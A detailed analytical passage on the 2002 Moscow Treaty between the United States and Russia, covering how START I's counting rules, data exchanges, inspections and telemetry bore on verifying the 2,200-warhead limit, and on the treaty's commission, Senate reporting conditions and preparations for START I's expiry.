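The navy had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left the ballistic missile tubes in place. Their 96 tubes, at six warheads each, accounted for 576 attributed warheads. The air force had removed all 50 Peacekeepers without destroying the silos, which at eight warheads each accounted for another 400. The 47 B-1 bombers counted as one warhead each. Together these come to 1,023 warheads, or 27 per cent of the difference.

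The other 2,767 come from downloading, submarines in overhaul and the bomber rules. The share from each can only be estimated, because the United States did not publish a breakdown of its 2,126 warheads. The estimates in the table assume two submarines in overhaul and an average of four warheads on each Trident missile, as the Union of Concerned Scientists reported. They also use Kristensen's figure of about 520 warheads on the whole ICBM force.

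| Source of the difference | Calculation | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Four converted submarines | 96 tubes × 6 | 576 |
| Empty Peacekeeper silos | 50 × 8 | 400 |
| B-1 bombers | 47 × 1 | 47 |
| **Subtotal from START I data** | | **1,023** |
| Two submarines in overhaul | 48 tubes × 8 | 384 |
| Downloading on the other twelve submarines | 288 missiles × (8 − 4) | 1,152 |
| Minuteman III: downloading and 50 more empty silos | 1,200 − about 520 | about 680 |
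| B-52 and B-2 bombers | What remains | about 550 |
| **Total** | 5,916 − 2,126 | **3,790** |

The first three rows agree with the START I data. For January 2009, the U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) lists 96 tubes for the older Trident I missile with 576 warheads and 336 tubes for the Trident II with 2,688. The total of 3,264 warheads matches the submarine total for July. Subtracting the 400 Peacekeeper warheads from the July ICBM total leaves 1,200 for 500 Minuteman III launchers, or 2.4 each, which fits a missile that START I counted as carrying one to three. The Congressional Research Service elsewhere puts the capacity of the four converted submarines at nearly 800 warheads, which corresponds to eight per tube, whereas START I attributed only six to the Trident I.

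The lower rows are less certain because the ICBM figure dates from February, and the air force was still retiring one type of Minuteman warhead that spring. The split between ICBMs and bombers could therefore be wrong by several dozen warheads. If the rows are right, about 450 of the 2,126 warheads were bomber weapons, close to the roughly 500 cruise missiles that the Congressional Research Service assumed for the B-52s.

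START I's rules could also give the lower number. A B-52 could carry up to 20 cruise missiles but counted as ten warheads at most. According to the Congressional Research Service, the July force would have totaled more than 7,000 warheads if START I had counted everything the B-52s and B-2s could carry. The attributed total was not an estimate of the warheads present, and the actual number could be higher.

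The START I total could even rise while the number of operationally deployed warheads fell, so someone who had only that total would conclude that the American arsenal was growing. In January 2009 the American total under START I was 5,576, and by July it was 340 higher. The United States had listed the 50 empty Peacekeeper silos as Minuteman III silos in January, at what works out as one warhead each, but in July it listed them as Peacekeeper silos at eight each. That added 350 warheads, and a reduction of ten bombers subtracted ten. Over roughly the same months, by Kristensen's account, the number of operationally deployed warheads fell from 2,203 to 2,126.

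### The dispute over delivery vehicles

Russia wanted START I's rules because they would have made American reductions hard to reverse. When the Pentagon's review showed that the United States planned to store the warheads it removed, Russian negotiators asked it to destroy them. The Americans replied that no earlier treaty had required this. In mid-March Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, conceded that both sides could store such warheads "for some period of time" but would eventually have to eliminate them.

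Russia then tried to achieve the same thing through the counting rules. Some reports suggest that it wanted a stricter version of START I's rules, under which each missile would have counted as carrying the most warheads it could hold, even if some had been removed. A Trident II with room for twelve warheads would then have counted as twelve, even with four on board, and seven American submarines would have used up 2,016 of the 2,200 warheads allowed. To get under the limit, the United States would have had to destroy missiles, launchers and bombers, which would have left nothing to carry its stored warheads.

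Such rules would have burdened Russia much less. It had fewer delivery vehicles than the United States, with less room on them for extra warheads, and was going to scrap many of them anyway.

The United States refused mainly because it wanted to be able to put warheads back. It also had practical objections. Destroying launchers by START I's procedures was expensive. The navy did not want to cut the missile tubes out of the submarines it was converting, and the air force feared that removing a bomber's nuclear equipment might limit the plane's conventional uses. Myers reminded senators how valuable conventional bombers had just been in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the planned American force would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads if the limit had included every warhead that the converted submarines, the submarines in overhaul and the bombers assigned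 to conventional missions could carry. The administration could not have kept that force under START I's rules and still promised a limit of 2,200.

In the U.S. Senate hearings, Biden agreed that no earlier treaty had required the destruction of warheads, but he thought the American argument overlooked launchers. Earlier treaties had required their destruction, so a stored warhead could not quickly go back into service. Under the Moscow Treaty, he said, both the warhead and its launcher could survive, and "you could rapidly marry them up again". He asked Powell whether the administration had left out the destruction of launchers so that it could return to 6,000 warheads overnight. Powell did not answer directly, but replied that each side was free to decide how to distribute its warheads within the limit.

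Powell also doubted that either country would maintain forces it did not need. He recalled watching a park of Soviet tanks east of the Urals that Western officials had feared might return to Europe. He eventually realised it was "the biggest junkyard in the world". He expected Russia's surplus launchers to become junk too, and Biden agreed that Russia would struggle to afford them. The comparison was less reassuring about the United States, because it could afford to maintain its launchers and intended to keep many.

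### What the stored warheads made possible

The American total of 2,126 was a small part of the country's warheads. Kristensen estimated in February 2009 that the military stockpile held about 5,200 warheads, of which some 2,200 were deployed strategic warheads, 500 were tactical and about 2,500 were in reserve. About 4,200 more had left the stockpile and were waiting to be dismantled. The government disclosed the number of operationally deployed warheads but kept the size of the stockpile and the reserve secret. The deployed number was easy to confuse with the size of the whole stockpile, which an Associated Press report had recently put at about 2,300.

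The existing missiles had room for most of the reserve, if enough of the stored warheads were of the right types. The 288 missiles on the twelve submarines not in overhaul carried about 1,152 warheads and could have held 3,456. The 450 Minuteman IIIs still in their silos carried about 520 and could have held 1,350. Together, these missiles could have carried about 3,100 more warheads.

Myers told senators that one of the treaty's advantages was that the United States could temporarily raise its deployed warheads if circumstances required it and still meet the December 2012 deadline. Biden worried about how other countries would interpret a force that could return to between 5,700 and 6,200 warheads. Powell answered that the Russians understood American forces well, had made the same calculation and had agreed to the limit anyway. Russia agreed only after it had tried and failed to change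 the terms.

NTI objected that a treaty that did not require warheads to be dismantled went against the principle of irreversibility, which the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had endorsed at their 2000 review conference. Powell told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty was significant progress towards the disarmament that the non-proliferation treaty requires. It was, by his measure, which was the number of warheads ready for use. But a government could undo that progress by taking warheads out of storage, and the Moscow Treaty did not require it to tell anyone.

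After the signing, General Yuriy Baluyevskiy, the first deputy chief of Russia's General Staff, still considered the question of stored warheads unresolved and suggested that the two sides discuss it in the Bilateral Implementation Commission. The United States did not endorse the idea, and the discussions never took place.

While START I lasted, its attributed numbers set a high limit on reloading. In 2009 the United States could have doubled the load on those 288 submarine missiles from four warheads to eight, the number START I attributed to each. Its deployed force would have grown by 1,152 warheads to 3,278, more than a thousand above the Moscow Treaty's ceiling. Its START I total would have stayed at 5,916, and the Moscow Treaty's ceiling did not apply until the end of 2012, so the United States would have broken neither treaty.

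## Checking the warhead limit with START I's data and inspections

While START I was in force, American analysts had a great deal of information about Russia's strategic forces, but Russia had given them no count under the Moscow Treaty to check. They had to build their own count to judge whether Russia was on course for 2,200 warheads. Under the American definition, they needed to know how many missiles Russia had in service, how many warheads each one carried and how many weapons were at the bomber bases. START I's measures were good for counting missiles and bombers, but they gave only a maximum for the warheads on each missile and, for each bomber, a fixed number of weapons that could be well below the real one.

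### Counting missiles and bombers

Each party had 30 days after the end of every six-month period to tell the other how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where they were. The figures tended to be too high, because empty silos and submarine tubes stayed on the list until their owner had eliminated them by the treaty's procedures. The U.S. State Department published summaries of the data with a note that "all data reflects specific START counting rules".

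The Russian totals fell steadily. The July 2006 figure comes from Boese's Arms Control Association article, *U.S. Reports on Nuclear Treaty Implementation*.

| Date | Russian delivery vehicles | Attributed warheads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 981 | 4,732 | U.S. State Department |
| July 2006 | 912 | 4,384 | Boese |
| July 2008 | 839 | 4,138 | NTI |
| January 2009 | 814 | 3,909 | U.S. State Department |
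| July 2009 | 809 | 3,897 | Congressional Research Service |

In four and a half years Russia removed 172 delivery vehicles and 835 attributed warheads from the list. This was good evidence that it was permanently reducing the force that could carry warheads, a reduction the Moscow Treaty did not require. It was much weaker evidence about how many warheads were in use, since a launcher might have stood empty for years before Russia destroyed it.

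Between exchanges, each side notified the other when it moved a missile or bomber, or planned to eliminate one. Analysts could use these notices to keep the list current and to look for missiles that were not on it. If a satellite photographed a missile arriving at a new base and Russia had sent no notice, the United States had reason to ask whether Russia was hiding something. But the notices tracked missiles and bombers, not warheads, so a crew could take four warheads off a missile, or put four back, without changing the missile's place on the list.

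Satellites and other remote sensors supplied the vast majority of the information each side needed to monitor START I, according to the Congressional Research Service. START I made this monitoring easier by banning concealment and requiring each side to display some of its weapons. For the Moscow Treaty, analysts could also use satellites to correct the official data. If they saw a submarine in dry dock, for example, they could leave its warheads out of their estimate of the deployed force. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in service carried, as the retired American diplomat Pifer (2010) noted in *New START*.

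Mobile missiles are harder to count from above. During the START I negotiations the United States wanted to ban them, fearing that the Soviet Union could hide extra ones in its large territory. It settled for a limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs and several measures for tracking the missiles. Under one of these measures, American monitors stayed permanently outside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and counted mobile ICBMs as they left the factory until START I expired. For the Moscow Treaty, the monitors were a safeguard against a hidden stock of missiles, which would have made any estimate of Russia's warheads too low. But they could not establish what Russia later loaded on the missiles they had counted. In July 2009 Russia's list included 191 mobile ICBMs with one attributed warhead each, about 5 per cent of its total attributed warheads.

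### Estimating the load on each missile

During a flight test, a missile transmits telemetry, which is measurements of its performance. An analyst could use these to work out how many reentry vehicles the missile released and how much it could lift. A government can withhold telemetry by encrypting the signal, jamming the other side's receivers, or recording the data on board and recovering it after the flight. The United States insisted on a nearly complete ban on these practices because it considered the data critical for checking START I's counting rules.

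The most useful figure was throw-weight, the combined weight of the warheads and other equipment at the front end of a missile. In the State Department's January 2009 data, it works out at 8.8 metric tons per SS-18 and 1.2 per SS-25, a mobile ICBM with one attributed warhead, so an SS-25 could not have lifted the ten warheads of an SS-18.

Telemetry also helped to enforce a rule that a party could not give an existing missile type more warheads than its attributed number unless it altered the missile enough to make it a "new type". According to Pifer, the rule was meant to stop a side from putting several warheads on an existing single-warhead missile. Russia listed 241 single-warhead ICBMs in July 2009, and putting three warheads on each would have added 482 to its total.

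Flight tests could show how many warheads a type of missile could carry, but not how many a particular missile was carrying. The SS-18 had flown with 12 or 14 warheads in tests, and START I counted it as carrying 10, but an SS-18 in its silo might have held 14, 10 or 4.

NTI counts twelve types of on-site inspection under START I. The most relevant to the warhead limit was the short-notice check on the number of reentry vehicles on a deployed missile. Inspectors could not search wherever they liked for violations. But the Congressional Research Service judged that they arrived at declared bases with so little warning that the host would have found it difficult to hide evidence of one.

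START I inspections were a weak check on the Moscow Treaty's limit because they confirmed only that a missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the data base listed. An SS-18 inspected in 2009 would have complied with START I whether it held ten reentry vehicles or six, so the inspectors had no need to establish how many were missing. The Congressional Research Service warned that they might not be able to identify the actual number on a missile if it was lower than the number in the data base. Powell had told the Senate that confirming a lower number was technically feasible, but Russia was under no obligation to allow it.

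Even an exact count would have helped only a little, because Russia had not made the kind of declaration that American officials proposed in 2002. If inspectors had found six warheads on one SS-18, they still would not have known how many warheads the other 103 carried.

START I did allow a party to reduce the number of warheads attributed to up to three types of missile. The new number applied to every missile of the type, and inspectors would then hold the party to it. The United States used this provision for the Minuteman III and the Trident II. If the reduction was more than two warheads per missile, the party also had to replace the platform that held the warheads with one that had no room for the old load. Either government could have used the procedure to bring its START I total closer to the number of warheads it had deployed. But replacing the platforms would have made it much harder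 to put the warheads back, an option the United States wanted to keep.

Inspections could not establish even a maximum number of warheads for bombers. Pifer reports that neither country normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so an inspector who looked inside one would have found none. START I counted each Russian bomber as eight warheads, half of the 16 cruise missiles it could be equipped to carry, but that number did not indicate how many weapons were stored in the bunkers at the bomber's base.

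### Russia's total in July 2009

The Congressional Research Service lists Russia's ICBMs and bombers by type in the START I data for July 2009, the last before the treaty expired. The ICBMs had 2,001 attributed warheads and the bombers had 608. Russia's total was 3,897, which leaves 1,288 for submarine missiles. The submarine total was the same in January, so the table uses the State Department's submarine breakdown for that month.

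| Weapon | Number | Attributed warheads each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 ICBM | 104 | 10 | 1,040 |
| SS-19 ICBM | 120 | 6 | 720 |
| SS-25 and SS-27 ICBMs | 241 | 1 | 241 |
| **All ICBMs** | **465** | | **2,001** |
| SS-N-18 submarine missile | 96 | 3 | 288 |
| SS-N-20 submarine missile | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| SS-N-23 submarine missile | 96 | 4 | 384 |
| RSM-56 (Bulava) submarine missile | 36 | 6 | 216 |
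| **All submarine missiles** | **268** | | **1,288** |
| **Bombers** | **76** | **8** | **608** |
| **Total** | **809** | | **3,897** |

The total was 1,697 above the Moscow Treaty's limit. This was not evidence of a violation, because Russia did not have to meet the limit for another three and a half years and the total counted attributed warheads. It was useful as an upper bound only for missiles, since Russia could not have had more than 3,289 warheads on its declared missiles without exceeding an attributed number that inspectors could check. The 76 bombers counted as 608 weapons but could have carried 1,216, at 16 cruise missiles each, which would have raised the combined total to 4,505.

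START I's data gave no useful lower bound on the number of warheads on Russia's missiles. A missile built for ten warheads may carry one, and some of the listed launchers were empty. Russia's START I total would have been the same whether its missiles carried 3,000 warheads or 1,500.

An analyst could narrow the range by excluding launchers that had no usable missile. Russia had retired the SS-N-20, the missile of its large Typhoon submarines, and was still developing the Bulava. The two missiles accounted for 616 attributed warheads, and excluding them lowers the maximum for missiles to 2,673. To narrow the range further, the analyst had to know which other submarines were out of service, which silos were empty and how many warheads the remaining missiles carried. The United States depended on its own intelligence for this information.

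START I's data alone could have proved compliance only if Russia's force had become small enough to be within the limit even when fully loaded. The Congressional Research Service sketched two forces that Russia might have had within about ten years. In the first, Russia built 30 three-warhead missiles a year and had 2,064 warheads, including 12 on each of 65 bombers. With 16 on each bomber, the total would be 2,324, so the data alone could not have proved compliance. In the second, Russia built only ten single-warhead missiles a year and had 1,624 warheads, or 1,884 with fully loaded bombers. START I's data would then have been enough to show that Russia complied, if START I had still been in force.

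The same Congressional Research Service report also gives a much higher total for Russia, 4,864 warheads on 839 launchers, in a table that the text describes as July 2009 data. But the table's rows for ICBMs (2,018), submarine missiles (1,488) and bombers (632) add up to 4,138. NTI gives the same 4,138 warheads on 839 launchers for July 2008, so the rows appear to be a year old and the printed total is wrong. The 4,864 may have been left over from an earlier edition, since it is higher even than Russia's total for January 2005. Relying on it would have overstated Russia's START I total by 967 warheads.

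The older rows also help explain how a START I total could fall without any change in the deployed force. Between July 2008 and January 2009, Russia's total fell by 229 warheads. The removal of 20 submarine tubes accounted for 200 of these, or ten per tube. Only the SS-N-20 counted as ten warheads, and Russia had already retired that missile. The tubes were probably from a Typhoon submarine, in which case most of the six-month reduction consisted of warheads that Russia had not been deploying.

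### Estimates of what Russia had deployed

Estimates of Russia's deployed warheads published in 2009 and early 2010 were much lower than its START I total. Pifer wrote in April 2010 that most analysts believed Russia had between 2,600 and 2,700, in line with Kristensen's 2009 estimate and somewhat above the Union of Concerned Scientists' estimate.

The estimates agree within about 200 warheads, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because the analysts all used the same START I data and filled the gaps with assumptions. If they had all assumed the same wrong number of warheads on each SS-18, for example, their estimates would all have been wrong in the same direction.

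New START data allowed a partial test in 2011. The treaty counted the warheads actually on missiles, plus one for each bomber, and under those rules Russia had 1,537 in February of that year. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen subtracted 76 for the bombers, which left 1,461 on missiles. His latest estimate for the missiles had been off by 122, or about 8 per cent. He concluded that the New START count more or less confirmed a long-held suspicion that Russia normally loaded its missiles with as many warheads as they could carry.

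If he was right, START I's attributed numbers had been roughly accurate for Russian missiles in service, and the excess came mainly from launchers that Russia no longer used. Satellites are well suited to finding such launchers. The American force was harder to judge from outside because the United States had removed warheads from so many of its missiles. The American START I total was about 2.8 times the country's own count of deployed warheads in 2009, while Russia's total was roughly one and a half times the usual estimates. The United States published its count, but neither treaty gave Russian inspectors the right to check it.

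The 2011 figure could not establish how many warheads Russia had deployed under the Moscow Treaty. It came nearly two years after START I's last data, and Russia had been retiring old missiles in the meantime. It also left out the weapons stored at bomber bases, which the American definition included. In 2009 it was reasonable to assume that Russian missiles were fully loaded, but START I's inspectors could not confirm it.

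Even specialists sometimes mixed the two kinds of count. In the same article, Kristensen gives START I's last count of Russian delivery vehicles as 630, but the official total was 809. The lower number probably leaves out launchers that were no longer in use.

### What dismantlement aid added

Powell told the Senate in 2002 that the two countries would have enough opportunities to learn about each other's forces without a formal monitoring regime. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of his testimony, he pointed in particular to the Cooperative Threat Reduction (Nunn-Lugar) programme of dismantlement aid, which he said provided information and assurances about the status of Russia's nuclear programmes.

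The programme's best evidence on the warhead limit was that a particular missile, silo or submarine no longer existed. Russia could not return warheads to a launcher that had been cut up at American expense, so each launcher destroyed lowered the maximum number of warheads Russia could deploy. Much of this evidence duplicated START I's, because the treaty's inspectors also visited elimination sites, but having two separate sources made a false report harder to sustain.

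The Americans learned little from dismantlement work about the missiles that Russia kept. They could learn that Russia had scrapped 20 SS-18s but not whether the next 20 carried ten warheads each or five. Destroying a missile also did not account for its warheads, which Russia could store. The programme covered only weapons that Russia had chosen to give up, which were the least likely to put it over the limit.

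The Senate hoped for somewhat more, and its resolution approving the Moscow Treaty required an annual report on how the aid could best help Russia carry out the treaty and maintain "the security and accurate accounting" of its nuclear weapons. Accurate accounting would have been valuable for safety whoever saw the results, but it would have helped an American analyst only if Russia had shared them.

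### "Important data" and "additional data"

The State Department assessed START I's value in its annual reports to Congress on the Moscow Treaty. The 2005 report, dated 20 May in the department's *Other Releases*, said that START I's verification regime provided "important data" for monitoring the Moscow Treaty. The next report, released in October 2006, changed this to "additional data". Boese found the earlier phrase in every previous report and thought that the new one appeared to diminish START I's value.

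START I was still as informative as before. Inspectors had the same rights, and Russia still sent its data every six months. But in September 2006 American and Russian officials had begun to discuss what should follow START I, and the Bush administration did not want another treaty like it. The Congressional Research Service considered the change in wording important because some analysts were arguing that the two countries should keep START I's monitoring until the end of the Moscow Treaty. The administration would have found it awkward to call the data important while resisting a treaty to replace START I, though neither Boese nor the Congressional Research Service reports an official explanation for the change in wording.

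"Additional" was technically defensible, because START I could not establish how many warheads Russia had deployed, and its data supplemented what the United States learned from satellites and other intelligence. But the word understates the importance of START I's list of launchers. Without inspections and regular data, American analysts would have had to estimate the number of Russian missiles as well as the number of warheads on them.

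Outsiders could not judge how much START I had contributed to the official American estimate of Russia's warheads. The public version of the 2006 report listed 3,878 deployed American warheads at the end of 2005 but gave no figure for Russia. According to Boese, the classified version reportedly included the Russian figures.

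## Consulting and reporting in place of verification

Before the Senate voted on the Moscow Treaty, Bush administration officials promised lawmakers frequent talks with Moscow about both countries' nuclear forces. The treaty provided for a commission, and the two governments also set up a working group on transparency. The Senate required a yearly report from the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, few of the promised talks took place, and the administration kept its estimate of Russia's warheads secret.

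### The Bilateral Implementation Commission

The treaty gave the commission no agenda. In a fact sheet of 24 May 2002, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, the White House said of the commission only that the parties would use it to discuss issues related to the treaty. The White House also promised further talks on "additional ways to enhance transparency and predictability".

American officials indicated that the commission would work out the transparency and verification measures that the negotiators had left aside. Several Russian officials and analysts, including Baluyevskiy, wanted to use it to deal with stored warheads instead. In principle, Russia could have allowed more inspections in return for limits on the American reserve, but the commission agreed on neither.

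Even arranging a first meeting took most of a year. In the summer of 2003 the State Department told Congress that the commission would meet before the end of the year to discuss its operating procedures, but it did not. *U.S.-Russian Arms Reduction Body Yet to Meet*, an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine *Arms Control Today*, reports that Bolton raised the matter with Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Kislyak, in Moscow in late January 2004, but they set no date. Russian media reports suggested that the two sides disagreed about how to set up the commission. In February the State Department said that "no issues have arisen that require a meeting now", although Article III requires two meetings a year whether or not issues arise.

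The commission first met in Geneva on 8–9 April 2004, ten months after the treaty entered into force. George Look of the State Department and Andrey Maslov of the Russian foreign ministry led the two delegations. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Still SORTing Out Nuclear Reductions* quotes an American official as saying that the meeting "got off on a good foot" and that the two sides had exchanged their plans for future reductions "to the extent they exist". Both had broad outlines and some near-term goals, but no exact schedules. The official called Russia's plans for 2012 "less certain" than the American ones, which were also unfinished. Rumsfeld reportedly did not sign a plan for the future American stockpile until 19 April, because the Pentagon and the Department of Energy disagreed about how many warheads to keep in reserve.

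Such an exchange can help analysts decide what to look for. If Russia had said it would retire a particular submarine in 2005, for example, American analysts could have looked for signs of this in satellite images. But either government could change its plans without telling the other.

At two meetings a year, the commission would have met about fifteen times over the life of the treaty. The Congressional Research Service reports that it "rarely met", partly because the treaty had so few rules that the parties had little to discuss. The report doesn't give the number of meetings or their dates.

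### The working group on transparency

The governments could also discuss verification in the Consultative Group for Strategic Security, the forum of foreign and defence ministers that Bush and Putin had created in their Joint Declaration. It had a working group on the transparency of strategic offensive forces, which was supposed to address monitoring and verification under the Moscow Treaty. According to Boese, the working group reportedly met only four times in three years because the two sides could not agree on an agenda.

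The working group last met in January 2005. In August 2006 a Pentagon spokesperson told Arms Control Today that a "new forum" had replaced it, but did not explain why. The forum was a dialogue between Kislyak and Robert Joseph, an American undersecretary of state. *United States and Russia Pursue Strategic Security Dialogue* (McCormack, 2006), a State Department press statement, describes it as covering "a broad range of security challenges". Kislyak and Joseph also discussed what should follow START I. The two countries no longer had a group specifically tasked with finding ways to monitor the Moscow Treaty's limit.

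### What the Senate required each year

When the Senate approved the treaty on 6 March 2003, it attached two conditions that bound the president and six declarations that did not. The first condition concerned dismantlement aid. The second, a response to senators' worries about the lack of a timetable and interim limits, required a report on how both countries were carrying out the treaty. The president had to submit it within 60 days of the treaty's entry into force and then by 15 April each year, with a classified version if necessary. The report had to cover:

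- American strategic nuclear force levels on the previous 31 December, and "a best estimate" of Russia's;
- the reductions each side planned for the current year, as far as possible;
- each side's plans for meeting the limit by the end of 2012, as far as possible;
- any measures, including verification or transparency measures, that either side had taken or proposed to assure the other that it still intended to meet the limit and was able to;
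- relevant information learned through START I's verification measures, and whether the government was considering extending them beyond December 2009;
- any information, "insufficiency of information" or other situation that might call either side's intent or ability into question;
- anything either side had done or proposed to address such concerns or make the treaty work better.

The first item acknowledges that the United States could count its own warheads but would have to estimate Russia's. It does not state which counting method the estimate should use. The item on START I required the administration to tell the Senate each year, from 2003 onwards, whether it was doing anything about that treaty's expiry. The phrase "insufficiency of information" was the closest the Senate came to making up for the missing inspections. It would have required a president to report having too little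 information to be confident of Russian compliance, even without evidence of wrongdoing.

The condition bound only the American president, so it could not make Russia supply information. It also did not require him to state whether Russia was complying. The law on New START was stricter. In its report on that treaty for 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) had to address whether it could certify Russian compliance, and it recorded that Russia had failed to provide data the treaty required. Under the Moscow Treaty, Russia could withhold its warhead count without breaking any rule.

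In the declarations, the Senate asked for briefings before each commission meeting and within 30 days after it. It also encouraged the president to finish the American reductions before the deadline.

Lugar was less sure that Russia could finish on time. In a commentary quoted in the Acronym Institute's *Key Senate Committee Endorses Moscow Treaty* (2003), he wrote that "without US assistance Russia cannot meet the timetable of its obligations". Russia needed money to dismantle missiles and submarines safely, but it could have met the limit by storing warheads, as the United States did.

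### What the State Department published

In its first report, in the summer of 2003, the State Department admitted that it did "not yet know how Russia intends to count its reductions". Five years later, the United States was still unsure how many strategic warheads Russia had deployed, according to *START Anew*, a talk by the Arms Control Association's director (Kimball, 2008).

The 2006 report came out in October, six months late. Its public version was the first to give a precise number of deployed American warheads, 3,878. Two years earlier, Arms Control Today had put the deployed American force at nearly 6,000, close to its START I total. According to Boese, the department also listed the missiles, submarines and bombers that the United States expected to have in 2012, but published no such details for Russia. It wrote that both parties were "fully committed" to the reductions and that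 it foresaw no obstacles. It reported that the administration had "no formal position, as yet" on extending START I's verification. Every report up to then had predicted "increasing openness" between the two countries, even though the transparency working group had stopped meeting.

The next report, in July 2007, put the American total at 3,696. Arms Control Today's *No Progress on Missile Defense, Nukes* notes that Russia's "estimated" total again appeared only in a secret version. Kimball gives the American figure for the start of 2008, and Kristensen gives those for February and May 2009. *United States Moves Rapidly Toward New START Warhead Limit* (Kristensen 2010) reports the last figure in the table, which is for a date 26 days after START I expired.

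| Date | American operationally deployed warheads | Change since previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | 3,878 | |
| 31 December 2006 | 3,696 | −182 |
| Start of 2008 | 2,871 | −825 |
| 5 February 2009 | 2,203 | −668 |
| May 2009 | 2,126 | −77 |
| 31 December 2009 | 1,968 | −158 |

According to Kristensen, the United States first planned to reach 2,200 warheads in 2012, then moved the date to 2010, and got there in early 2009. Because the pace of reductions was uneven, a single annual figure was of little use in predicting whether a country would meet the deadline. At its 2006 rate, the United States would still have had about 2,600 warheads at the end of 2012, but in 2007 it removed more than four times as many as in 2006.

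The public had no comparable series of figures for Russia. By May 2009 NNSA, the agency responsible for maintaining American warheads, stated on its website that both nations were "on track" to reduce their operationally deployed warheads to the limit. "Operationally deployed" was an American category that Russia did not accept and outsiders found hard to apply to Russian forces. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009), a website that tracks those forces, counted 608 delivery vehicles able to carry 2,683 warheads in July 2009, far fewer than START I's total, probably because it left out launchers no longer in use. Even this count included at least two submarines in overhaul, which the American method would have excluded.

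Boese reported in 2006 that analysts expected Russia's ageing arsenal to shrink below even 1,700 warheads, so "on track" to meet the limit was still a reasonable forecast. But it did not establish how many warheads Russia had. By late 2004, the intelligence agencies had reportedly told the administration that Russia might be able to deploy a few hundred warheads above the 2,200 limit without detection.

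### Why compliance disputes hardly arose

The treaty set no interim ceilings, so the two sides had little to dispute before the last day of 2012. Suppose American analysts had concluded in 2006 that Russia had put 300 more warheads on its missiles, while staying within START I's attributed numbers. The president might have had to tell the Senate, and American officials could have raised the matter in the commission, but Russia could have correctly replied that it had broken no rule.

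A dispute over whether a party had met the deadline would have been hard to pursue. Governments need time to collect and assess evidence, so any complaint would probably have come after 31 December 2012. By then the treaty and its commission would have expired, unless the parties had extended the treaty.

New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, which removed the deadline. The preamble to New START, in the text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), reflects the difference between the two older treaties. The parties recognised that "the reduction levels envisaged by the START Treaty were achieved", but they only welcomed the "implementation" of the Moscow Treaty. When they signed New START in April 2010, neither country was yet required to have reached the Moscow Treaty's limit.

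The Congressional Research Service concluded from official and unofficial reports that both sides had implemented the treaty smoothly. Smooth implementation is weak evidence that both would have complied in 2012. Russia could have had either 2,000 or 3,000 deployed warheads in 2010 without breaking the treaty, so neither number would have given grounds for a dispute. The falling totals under START I are better evidence that Russia was reducing its forces.

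The American record is stronger because the United States published its count and was under 2,200 warheads more than three years before the deadline. But Bush had chosen that number to suit American plans, so reaching it is weak evidence that the treaty would have restrained a government that wanted more.

While the treaty was in force, the two governments disagreed about how to set up the commission and what to put on the working group's agenda. The treaty's only recurring obligation before 2012 was to hold commission meetings twice a year, and the parties did not keep to that schedule.

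## Preparing for START I's expiry, 2006–2009

The American and Russian governments agreed in 2006 that some of START I's monitoring should continue after the treaty expired in December 2009. Russia wanted a binding treaty that also limited weapons, but the Bush administration preferred voluntary cooperation. The Obama administration accepted a binding treaty in 2009, which left the negotiators about eight months to write one. They did not finish in time, nor did they agree on a temporary arrangement to cover the delay.

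### The gap that senators saw in 2002

While the Senate was considering the Moscow Treaty, Lugar had asked Powell and Rumsfeld about the gap between START I's expiry and the new treaty's. Lugar (2009), in *START Treaty Inspections Legislation*, quoted their answers in a speech to the Senate a month before START I expired. Powell had said the question "did not seem to be something that was pressing at the moment". He said American officials had considered extending START I's verification in separate talks, or making greater use of transparency measures under the Moscow Treaty, and had "some 7 years to find an answer". Rumsfeld confirmed the gap, "from 2009 to 2012, exactly", but saw "plenty of time" to decide what to do about it and hoped for something better than START I.

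According to Lugar, senators understood that the administration would start work with Russia on verification for the Moscow Treaty, but nothing came of it. In the answers he quoted, Powell and Rumsfeld promised less than that. They told senators how much time remained before START I expired, but not when talks would begin or which remedy they preferred. The Senate settled for annual reports on the question, and in October 2006 the State Department still had no formal position.

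### Five ways to keep some monitoring

Article XVII of START I allowed the parties to extend the treaty for five years, or until a later agreement replaced it. An extension would have kept every inspection, notification and data exchange in force until December 2014, under procedures familiar to both sides. Kyl (2009), a Republican senator, was still arguing two weeks before the treaty expired that the United States would have been "very well served with a simple 5 year extension". According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence officials argued that without START I's measures they could not assess with confidence whether Russia was complying with the Moscow Treaty.

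But extending START I would have prolonged its restrictions along with its monitoring. Russia was developing the RS-24, a mobile missile with three warheads. The Congressional Research Service classed it as a variant of the single-warhead SS-27, so deploying it with three would have violated START I. Pikayev (2010) reports in *START Follow on Treaty* that Russian officials maintained it was a new system. Russia also considered the rules on mobile missiles unfair because the United States had no such missiles, and it objected to sharing telemetry because only Russia was testing new types of missile.

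The United States had complaints of its own. To show Russian inspectors the reentry vehicles on a submarine missile, the navy had to bring the submarine into port and move the missile into a handling building. When the military used retired missiles as targets in missile defence tests, it had to give Russia the telemetry from those flights, which could reveal something about the interceptors. Some officials also wanted to put conventional warheads on long-range missiles without counting them under a treaty.

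The American complaints were mostly about cost, inconvenience and weapons that the United States might deploy later. The Russian complaints included restrictions on the RS-24, a missile that Russian officials considered critical to their future forces, so an extension would have been harder for Moscow to accept. Yet Russia did not hurry to deploy the missile when START I expired. Pikayev notes that the defence ministry announced no deployment in late 2009 and no plans for 2010, despite earlier reports in the Russian media. He suggests economic or technical reasons, or a wish not to complicate the talks.

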